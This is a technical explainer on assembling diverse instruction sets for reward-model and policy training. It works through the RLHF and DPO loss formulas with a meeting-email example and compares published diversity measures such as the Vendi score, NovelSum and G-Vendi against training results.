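# Building diverse instruction sets for training reward and policy models

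## What an instruction set does in preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons. Someone picks the better of two responses to the same request, and developers use many thousands of these choices to make the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

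Every comparison starts from an instruction, or prompt, which is the text the model has to respond to, including any context or constraints. An instruction set is a collection of instructions for training, not including the responses that people or models later add. User-collected instructions are ones that people wrote, either while using a system or for a data-collection project. Model-generated instructions come from a language model, which often imitates or alters a small batch of examples called seed instructions.

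The instruction set determines which requests the model is trained on, and how often. Instruction diversity is how widely the instructions vary in task, subject, form and difficulty. Coverage is the share of the intended kinds of instruction that the set includes. A large set can lack both. For example, a million school maths problems include almost none of the tasks an office assistant has to do.

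### One email through every stage

After pretraining on web text, a language model only continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A post-trained model answers in two sentences and stops.

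Most later recipes for preference training build on one from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. Suppose their instruction set contained this request: "Write a short email declining Thursday's budget meeting. I have a clash, and I'd like the notes afterwards."

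The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A paid labeler writes a good email, and the developers train the model to predict it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). They usually don't train the model to predict the instruction, so it learns how to respond rather than how to ask, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies his book. The instruction still matters because the model learns to write that email in response to it.

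Next, the developers collect preferences. The fine-tuned model writes several drafts, and a labeler ranks them. If one draft declines in three courteous sentences and asks for the notes, while another invents a dental appointment, the labeler prefers the honest one. The two drafts and the labeler's choice form a preference pair. The developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes an instruction and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would prefer.

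The last step reuses the email request without a human answer or ranking. The model being trained, now called the policy model, writes a new draft. The reward model scores the draft, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring drafts more likely.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can shorten the process with DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no fresh drafts during training. Current recipes repeat and reorder all these stages. According to Lambert, DeepSeek's R1 was trained with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning.

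### The three formulas

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison, and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, each with its instruction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. The reward model's score is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

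Suppose the reward model scores the honest email 1.2 and the one with the invented dentist 0.3, a difference of 0.9. The predicted probability that a person prefers the honest email is then about 0.71, and the loss on this pair is 0.34. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.24, and training would raise the honest email's score relative to the other's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same instruction. Rafailov and colleagues state formally that adding an amount that depends only on the instruction to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't put scores for different instructions, such as 1.2 for an email and 0.8 for a poem, on a common scale. This isn't a problem for Best-of-N, the simplest use of a reward model, which samples N responses to an instruction and keeps the one with the highest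 score. It can be a problem in rejection sampling, where developers fine-tune the model on the selected responses. In Lambert's example, there are five instructions with four responses each. Taking the best response per instruction keeps all five instructions, while taking the five best responses overall keeps two for one instruction and none for another. The second method changes which instructions the model is fine-tuned on, and Lambert warns that it can favour easy prompts.

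For the policy, reinforcement learning maximises

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_\pi}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}_\pi$ is the instruction set for policy training. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to instruction $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. If a draft of the email is 55 times as probable under the policy as under the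 reference, the logarithm is about 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.4, which reduces a score of 1.5 to 1.1.

DPO starts from the same objective. Its exact solution is a policy in which each response has the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

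$Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, but it depends only on the instruction, and both responses in a pair answer the same instruction. In the difference of two rewards it cancels. Write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the change in a response's log-probability since training began. Putting the difference of rewards into the reward-model loss then yields

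$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The average is again over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, and the other symbols are as before. The policy and reference start out identical, so the initial loss on the email pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta$ again at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 once the policy has doubled the probability of the honest draft and halved the other's.

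### What follows from averaging over instructions

All three formulas are averages over instructions. If we sort the instructions into kinds, the total loss is $\sum_k p_k \mathcal{L}_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of kind $k$ and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the average loss on that kind. A kind with a tiny share has little effect on the total, even if the model does badly on it, and a kind with no share has none.

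Real instruction sets contain very uneven shares of different kinds of instruction. Ouyang and colleagues counted 45.6% of the instructions used for InstructGPT's reward model as open-ended generation, which would include the meeting email, and 1.9% as extracting information from a text. If the average loss were the same for every kind, doubling it on extraction alone would raise the total by 1.9%. Their full dataset was over 96% English.

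The reward model's instruction set determines where human judgments have corrected its scores, and the policy's set determines which requests the policy trains on. The KL penalty only partly makes up for differences between the two sets. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy from straying too far from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. But the penalty compares the policy's responses with a reference model's on the same instruction, so it doesn't affect which instructions come up. If policy training includes requests to redraft a lease and no preference pair concerned a contract, a response close to the reference model's can still get an unreliable score.

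How much this matters in practice depends on how well the models generalise, and the evidence from InstructGPT is mixed. The model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, though both were a tiny part of its training data. Ouyang and colleagues chose these examples by hand and did not measure the behaviour systematically, and they noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the false premise and offered several theories. They suspect that few of the training instructions contained false premises and that the model did not generalise well to them.

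The InstructGPT researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two compilations of public language-processing tasks, using about a million examples from each. On requests from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the FLAN model's responses to those of the ordinary supervised model, which was trained on only about 13,000 instructions, in 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 model's in 26.8%. The researchers attribute this to the compilations consisting largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task mix, because the training responses also differed and some of the 13,000 instructions came from OpenAI's customers, as the test requests did.

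OpenAI's contractors sorted instructions into categories by hand, but for large sets developers often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The meeting email would be close to "politely turn down a lunch invitation" and far from "sort this list in Python". A program can use these distances to find near-copies and gaps in a set too large for anyone to read through.

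### Diverse instructions, diverse responses, diverse judges

"Diverse preference data" can mean several things, and developers pay for each separately. If a set is full of requests to write emails, adding requests to summarise a contract or plan a week of meals raises its instruction diversity. Collecting eight drafts of the same email, some curt and some effusive, raises response diversity, which is how much the responses to a single instruction differ. Showing the same two drafts to people in Lagos, Osaka and Leeds raises the diversity of annotators, the people who judge the responses.

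In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) base their analysis on dividing preference data into annotations, instructions and response pairs. They argue that earlier work changes several of these at once, so a gain credited to better annotation may come from an unnoticed change in the instructions. For each instruction, they took four responses from the model being trained and four from a pool of other open models, so they could vary the responses while keeping the instructions fixed.

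More responses do not substitute for more instructions, because comparing responses to one instruction provides information mostly about that instruction. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per instruction. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled those pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they had to treat all the pairs from one instruction as a single training item.

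Making the instructions more diverse does not bring in new labelers. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and most comparisons got only one label because of cost. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. InstructGPT also split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the reward models generalize to other labelers hired the same way, but it is little evidence about anyone else.

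The remedy depends on which kind of diversity is missing. Besides going along with false premises, InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that this came partly from the labeling guidelines, which told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. If so, adding more ordinary questions under the same guidelines would have reinforced the hedging.

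### Why the reward model and the policy may need different sets

An instruction is useful for training the reward model only if it elicits responses that differ in quality and someone can tell which is better. A person or a machine has to judge the responses to each instruction. Policy training doesn't need these labels, but it does need a trustworthy reward and a policy that can still learn from the instruction. The meeting email might be useful for training the reward model, because courtesy is hard to score and people's judgments are informative, but wasted in policy training if the policy already writes such emails well.

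OpenAI assembled a separate dataset for each stage, with about 13,000 instructions for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for policy training. The first two mixed customers' requests with ones that labelers wrote, and the last held only customers' requests. Lambert points out that OpenAI's paper does not document whether instructions recur across stages. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for the reward model's and the policy's instruction distributions and gives different advice for each. It recommends as much and as diverse data as possible for the reward model, and a moderate number of high-quality instructions for the policy. Hou, Du and colleagues found that adding instructions helped the reward model more than adding responses.

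The kind of reward can also require the instruction sets to differ. A verifiable reward is one that a rule or program computes, such as a word count or a check of the final answer. For the instruction "Decline the meeting in under 60 words", a program can check the response's length but not its tact. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, ended training with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which the model gets a reward only if a check confirms its response. That stage used about 30,000 instructions, made up of maths problems and requests with precise, checkable constraints, compared with roughly a million for supervised fine-tuning. This method avoids a reward model's blind spots, but the policy practises only what a program can check.

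In DPO, the instructions in the preference pairs determine both where the implied reward is backed by data and what the policy trains on, so one set has to serve both purposes. That set can still differ from the supervised one. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024), which reuses Tülu 3's preference data, describes it as a mix of instructions from the supervised stage and instructions the model had not seen.

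## Deciding how much diversity is needed and measuring it

In an instruction set of fixed size, each new kind of instruction leaves less room for the others, so developers have to decide how diverse to make the set. The effect of diversity is hard to isolate in ordinary instruction sets, because sets that differ in diversity usually also differ in difficulty and response quality, and the model may have seen many of the tasks in pretraining. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoids these problems by using an artificial task.

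### How many rules a model has to see

The task is to rewrite a string of letters according to a rule. Given the rule "iss → art" and the string "mississippi", the model should output "martissippi", changing only the first match. Zhang and colleagues treat the rule as the instruction and the string as a separate input, so they could vary the number of rules and the number of strings per rule independently. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples, then tested them on 100,000 examples with new rules.

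Models trained on fewer than about 300 rules failed on new rules, even with more than 3,000 examples of each training rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules succeeded, even when there were so many rules that each had only a handful of examples. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules.

In a second version of the task, between 10% and 50% of the examples had a rule that didn't apply to the string, so the right answer was to return it unchanged. The threshold stayed at about 400. Below it, the models copied every input. They therefore scored perfectly on the examples where copying was correct, and a test made up mostly of those examples would have hidden the failure.

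To imitate the uneven shares of real instruction sets, the researchers kept the total at a million examples but distributed them by a power law, so that a few rules had most of them. With 10,000 rules or more, the skew did little harm. With 1,000, accuracy fell steeply when the skew was too great. Their explanation is that a rule with less than 0.1% of the examples is barely visible, so a skewed set of 1,000 rules works like a set of fewer than 500 rules. This explanation is incomplete, because 0.1% of a million is still 1,000 examples, and a handful per rule was enough in the large, evenly distributed sets.

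The restricted-rule variant is probably the most relevant to people who build instruction sets. The strings in each rule had to follow a pattern. In "repeated" rules every letter occurs several times in a row, as in "aaabbbccc". In "periodic" rules a whole sequence recurs, as in "abcabc", and in "mirror" rules a sequence alternates with its reverse, as in "abccbaabc". Models trained on a large set of rules of one type could handle new rules of the same type and strictness, but scored zero on looser ones. Mixing repeated and periodic rules didn't help, but models trained on all three types could handle rules with no pattern at all. Even with all three types, 500 rules were too few, while 5,000 gave high accuracy. The stricter the training patterns were, the harder it was for the models to generalise.

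The inputs also needed variety. When every training string contained exactly one match for its rule, a model trained on 1,000 rules got 41% right on strings with 1 to 20 matches. Training on strings with 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 matches raised this to 94%. With only 200 rules, accuracy was zero with both kinds of training strings.

The figures of 300 and 1,000 come from a small model that starts with no knowledge and learns one operation on 26 letters, so they shouldn't be used as targets for a real instruction set. But the general pattern seems to carry over to pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement. When trained on few rules, it too solved only the cases where it could copy the input. In a later version of the work, Zhang, Wang and Charton's *ONLY-IF* (2024), they trained Mistral 7B to apply algebraic identities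 to long expressions. With the training set fixed at 50,000 examples, training on more identities improved accuracy on unseen ones.

### Adding general instructions to a code set

Zhang, Wang and Charton's *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) also tests mixtures of real datasets. It starts with 20,000 examples from OSS-Instruct, a set of model-generated coding problems, and replaces some with examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose set. The scores below are the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and an extended version of each.

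| Code examples | General examples | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best with 2,000 general examples. With 5,000, DeepSeek-Coder lost nearly all of its gain, while CodeQwen lost about half. At 4,000, the two models have identical results on all four tests, probably because of a copying error. CodeQwen's entry is more suspicious because it is lower than the entries on either side.

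*ONLY-IF* puts more weight on a comparison with a much larger set. DeepSeek-Coder scored 66.4 after training on 75,000 code examples, 0.7 points below the best mixture of 20,000. The margin is small, and the comparison may not be like for like, because the 66.4 appears to belong to MagiCoder-DS, a model that another group trained. Zhang and colleagues also say they trained all the weights in their own 75,000-example runs "instead of LoRA", a method that saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. This suggests that they used LoRA for the smaller sets. The tables give one score per mixture and no spread across repeated runs.

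The mixtures that also total 75,000 examples allow a fairer comparison. Replacing 1,000 code examples with Alpaca examples gave a score of 68.1. Replacing 2,500 with an even mix of Alpaca examples and worked reasoning problems gave 68.4, the best result, but replacing 15,000 with the same mix gave 65.9, below the score for code alone. In both the small and the large set, one or two thousand general examples gave most of the benefit. If this holds elsewhere, developers should consider the number of general examples as well as their percentage, though differences of about a point are weak evidence for any exact ratio.

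### How much of the general-purpose gain is instruction following

For general-purpose models, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraInteract, a collection of maths, coding and logic problems, either alone or with part of it replaced by a broad instruction set, Alpaca or OpenOrca. They tested the models on coding, maths, general knowledge, reasoning and IFEval, a benchmark of over 500 prompts that measures whether a model follows precise instructions.

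Zhang and colleagues emphasise the overall average, on which broader sets nearly always do better, but much of the gain disappears in their average that excludes instruction following. The table shows the difference, in points, from a model trained on the same amount of UltraInteract alone. The smallest set included 10,000 examples of broad data, and the others included 20,000 each.

| Total examples | OpenOrca, all tests | OpenOrca, without instruction following | Alpaca, all tests | Alpaca, without instruction following |
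|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | +5.9 | +1.8 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| 40,000 | +5.9 | +0.7 | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| 60,000 | +5.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −2.6 |
| 80,000 | +4.2 | −0.4 | +1.6 | −0.8 |

So most of the OpenOrca gain comes from one benchmark. At 20,000 examples, OpenOrca raised the instruction-following score from 25.3 to 43.9. That is a real improvement, but it comes from adding a kind of request that UltraInteract mostly lacks, and it is weak support for the claim that breadth makes a model better at everything. (The published averages don't quite fit together either: no single weight for instruction following reproduces the overall scores, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.)

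The best evidence for diversity comes from the smallest set, where a model trained on 10,000 examples from UltraInteract and 10,000 from Alpaca scored 51.5 on the tests other than instruction following. A model trained on UltraInteract alone needed 80,000 examples to reach 51.6. In the larger sets, adding 10,000 OpenOrca examples worked better than adding 20,000. With the smaller addition, the model scored 1.5 points above the baseline at 60,000 examples and 0.3 above it at 80,000.

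### What this leaves open about preference training

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Two thousand Alpaca examples add new responses as well as new instructions, so we can't tell from the mixture experiments which of them helped.

These results don't show how many kinds of instruction a reward model or a policy needs. A preference for honesty might carry over from emails to contracts more easily than a new skill would, or it might not carry over at all. Hou and colleagues found that extra instructions helped the reward model more than extra responses did. This is consistent with the string experiments, but it concerns the number of instructions, not their range. Zhang and colleagues didn't use preference pairs in any of their experiments, so a developer can borrow the general idea from them but not a threshold or a mixing ratio.

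### Measuring with shared words

The rules in a string-rewriting task are easy to count, but real instructions aren't already sorted into categories. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a decomposition from outside language processing that splits diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly items fill them) and disparity (how much the categories differ). The string experiments fit this decomposition quite well. Adding rules increased variety, the power law reduced balance, and mixing the restricted types raised disparity.

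The measures that take the least compute compare words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual score is $2L/(m+n)$. Self-Instruct, an early method for generating instructions, uses ROUGE-L to reject candidates that are too similar to existing ones.

The requests "Write a short email declining Thursday's budget meeting" and "Write a short email announcing Thursday's budget meeting" have opposite purposes, but they share seven of their eight words in order, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.88. "Tell my manager I can't attend the finance review on Thursday" paraphrases the first request but scores 0 against it. A developer using ROUGE-L to filter out duplicates would therefore discard the second request, which is a new task, and keep the paraphrase.

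Self-BLEU measures how much the instructions in a set overlap in wording. For each instruction, it calculates the share of its short word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the other instructions. It combines these shares into a single score and averages the scores over the set, so a high self-BLEU means low diversity. Paraphrases with new wording lower self-BLEU just as new tasks do, and so does nonsense such as "gravely seven of stapler the", which has hardly any sequences in common with other instructions.

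### Measuring with distances between embeddings

With embeddings, we can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. For example, a set of four instructions might contain three versions of a request for an email declining the budget meeting and one request to sort a list in Python. Suppose any two of the email requests have a similarity of 0.9, and the Python request has a similarity of 0 to each of them, though real embeddings seldom give exactly 0. Distance is one minus similarity.

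The average distance over all six pairs is 0.55. This measure is popular but detects repetition poorly, as Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They built one type of training set with 10,000 examples, of which only 100 were unique. Its average pairwise distance was 0.634, the same as for 10,000 examples drawn at random from the full pool, yet the model trained on it did far worse than the one trained on the random sample. Most pairs in such a set are still far apart, so the identical pairs barely lower the average.

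Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from each instruction to the closest other one, averaged over the set. In the example, each email has a neighbour at distance 0.1 and the Python request has its nearest at 1, so the average is 0.33. This measure detects repetition but can exaggerate its effect. If someone duplicated the entire set, every instruction would have an exact copy and the score would drop to 0, even though the range of requests hadn't changed. Conversely, one isolated piece of nonsense raises the average because it is far from everything else.

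### Counting clusters and tags

Another approach is to sort the instructions into groups and measure how evenly they are spread across the groups. A clustering algorithm such as k-means sorts nearby embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. If $p_k$ is the share of instructions in cluster $k$, the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is highest when the clusters are equally full. Its exponential is an effective number of clusters. Our four instructions form two clusters with shares of three quarters and one quarter, so the effective number of clusters is 1.75.

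Cluster entropy doesn't measure variation within a cluster. A set with one instruction per cluster, each repeated a thousand times, gets a perfect score. The developer also chooses the number of clusters, and if it is large, groups of paraphrases can end up as separate clusters. Nonsense instructions may form their own cluster and be counted as a new kind of request.

Tags have the advantage that people can read them. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses a tagger to label each example by its meaning and the user's intention, which produced about 6,600 tags. It defines diversity and complexity in terms of these tags. The meeting request might get one tag for email writing and one for declining an invitation. Its paraphrases should get the same two, so they wouldn't increase the number of distinct tags. The tagger can mistakenly give two names to one task or attach a plausible tag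 to gibberish. A single instruction that strings together a dozen unrelated demands could also add a dozen tags.

Lu and colleagues used tags to pick 6,000 examples from open datasets for both complexity and diversity. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, the resulting models beat open models trained on considerably larger sets. The result doesn't show how much diversity contributed separately from complexity.

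Tags are also the most natural way to check coverage, because a developer can list the intended kinds of instruction and count how many are present. Without such a list, a set made entirely of chess questions could get a decent diversity score.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow an idea from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. Their measure needs no clusters, just a table of similarities. Put the similarity of every pair of the $n$ instructions into a matrix $K$, with 1s on the diagonal. Divide it by $n$ and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which are never negative and add up to 1. Then

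$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Each eigenvalue can be read as the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. If all the instructions are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If no two are at all similar, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$.

For the four instructions, the matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.9&0\\0.9&1&0.9&0\\0.9&0.9&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

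The block of three emails has eigenvalues $1+2(0.9)=2.8$, $0.1$ and $0.1$, and the Python request adds an eigenvalue of 1. Dividing by 4 gives 0.7, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.25. Their contributions to the entropy are 0.250, 0.092, 0.092 and 0.347, which add up to 0.781, and $\exp(0.781)$ is about 2.18. So the set is slightly more diverse than two unrelated instructions, because the emails differ a little from each other.

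The Vendi score's advantage over average distance is clearest in larger sets. With two, four and eight equally common and unrelated kinds, the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8, while the average dissimilarity rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88. Finding the eigenvalues of the full matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$, but with embeddings of $d$ numbers each, this falls to about $d^2n$, which is practical for large sets.

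It can still mislead. The next table shows how adding a fifth instruction to the set affects each measure, calculated from its definition. We assume the nonsense instruction has similarity 0 to every other instruction and forms its own cluster.

| Measure | Original four | With a fourth email paraphrase | With a copy of the Python request | With a line of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
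| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Effective number of clusters | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 2.59 |
| Vendi score | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.33 | 3.08 |

Adding a copy of the Python request raises three of the four measures because it makes the set more balanced, even though it adds no new task. Adding nonsense raises all four, and by larger amounts. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality, and the same advice applies to the other three.

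### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to fix two problems that they saw in existing measures. Average distance pays too much attention to faraway examples, and most distance measures undervalue crowded subjects such as maths and code, where two examples can look alike and still teach different things. NovelSum adds up a "novelty" score for each example:

$$v(x_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i(j)}\Big)^{\alpha}\,\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

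Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $\mathrm{rank}_i(j)$ is 1 for the example closest to $x_i$, 2 for the next and so on. With $\alpha=1$, the second-closest example counts half as much as the closest, and the third-closest counts a third as much. The density factor $\sigma(x_j)$ is the inverse of the average distance from $x_j$ to its ten nearest neighbours in the full pool the developer selects from. It stretches distances in crowded regions, and $\beta$, normally 0.5, controls how much.

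Ignoring density, each of the three emails has neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The plain sum is 1.2, of which the Python request contributes 1. The weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.33, or 0.48, which reflects the near-copies much better.

The density factor can't distinguish a subject that is crowded because it is rich from one that is crowded because the pool is full of paraphrases, so a badly deduplicated pool inflates distances in the wrong places. Nonsense also scores well, because its novelty depends on its distance to the other examples and on their density, not on the density around the nonsense itself. Yang and colleagues first removed samples shorter than 256 tokens because they had noticed that short samples were often of poor quality and tended to be outliers. Their results therefore don't test how NovelSum handles an uncleaned set.

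### G-Vendi

Two instructions can have very different meanings and still teach a model the same thing. For example, word problems about a baker and an astronaut may need the same arithmetic. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) try to directly measure what examples teach, using gradients instead of embeddings. An example's gradient lists how training on it would change each of the model's parameters. To a first approximation, a training step on example $z$ reduces the loss on example $z'$ in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, so examples with similar gradients are largely redundant.

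G-Vendi uses a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to calculate the gradient of $-\log P(y\mid x)$ for each instruction $x$ and its response $y$. It scales each gradient to length 1, compresses it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products, and then applies the Vendi formula to the compressed gradients.

Jung and colleagues tested the difference using two sets of maths problems written by a model. The first set came from 10,000 seed problems and only 100 personas (short descriptions of people, which give the problems different settings). The second came from 100 seeds and 10,000 personas, so the settings varied widely but the reasoning didn't. With 10,000 training examples, the set with varied reasoning led to a score of 54.8 on unfamiliar benchmarks, against 38.2 for the set with varied personas. G-Vendi correctly gave the set with varied reasoning a higher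 score, 63.2 against 51.9. The ordinary Vendi score on embeddings gave it a lower one, 22.0 against 24.5.

G-Vendi's drawback for building an instruction set is that the gradient depends on the response, so a developer can't calculate the score before collecting responses. The score also mixes instruction diversity with response diversity, since two very different answers to the same instruction can produce different gradients. In principle, nonsense can raise the score too, because a garbled example can push the parameters in an unusual direction. Jung and colleagues controlled for quality by producing all their data with the same pipeline.

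### How well the measures predict performance

Two groups tested diversity measures by training models on many datasets and checking whether models trained on higher-scoring datasets performed better. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 sets of 10,000 examples and Qwen-2.5-7B on 25, then tested the models on two chat benchmarks. Jung and colleagues made 300 training sets for maths and for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and tested on benchmarks unlike the training data. The figures below are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. Yang and colleagues' figures average two kinds of correlation coefficient, and Jung and colleagues' are rank correlations for their largest training sets.

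| Measure | LLaMA chat (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen chat (Yang and colleagues) | Maths (Jung and colleagues) | Language inference (Jung and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 | | |
| Entropy of word pairs | | | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Pairwise distance | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 | | |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 | | |
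| Entropy of skill tags | | | 0.81 | |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 | | |
| G-Vendi | | | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Neither group tested ROUGE-L or self-BLEU, but the related word-based measures they did test ranked last or near last. The new measures performed best in the papers that proposed them, and neither paper tested the other's. Yang and colleagues presumably used a variant of the Vendi score or rescaled it, because the values they list fall outside the range of 1 to 10,000 that the definition allows for their sets.

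NovelSum's correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it depends on the parameter settings. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 lowers it to 0.55, and changing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers it to 0.76. Much of the correlation may also come from separating very bad sets from decent ones. Across five ways of selecting examples from the full pool, NovelSum only ranges from 0.671 to 0.693, while the heavily duplicated sets score 0.461. Some of the other sets come from different sources, such as Dolly, written by a company's employees, and ShareGPT, which contains conversations with users, so their responses differ as well as their instructions.

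Better evidence comes from using the measure to choose data. When Yang and colleagues picked 10,000 examples one at a time to maximise NovelSum, the LLaMA model trained on them scored 6.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.18 for random selection and 6.33 for the best alternative. It also scored highest on AlpacaEval, the other benchmark. The scores are averages over three runs.

In experiments by Jung and colleagues, training on a varied set of 10,000 maths problems often gave better results on unfamiliar benchmarks than training on a narrower set of 100,000. On tests that resembled the training data, size mattered more, and extra diversity didn't reliably help beyond a fairly low level. A developer who knows exactly which requests the model will face therefore has less reason to add diversity.

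Su and colleagues point out that correlation with performance doesn't prove that a measure captures diversity. For example, Jung and colleagues found that perplexity had a correlation with performance of −0.63 for maths and +0.60 for language inference, even though it measures how surprising a text is to a language model rather than how diverse the data is.

Su and colleagues instead built sets of known diversity. They drew sentences from Wikipedia and varied the number of topics, the balance between them or the number of broad subject areas, then checked whether each of 21 measures put the sets in the right order. Graph Entropy, which is computed on a network linking the embeddings, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise distance at all. The benchmark doesn't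 include NovelSum or G-Vendi, and its results on Wikipedia sentences may not carry over to instructions.

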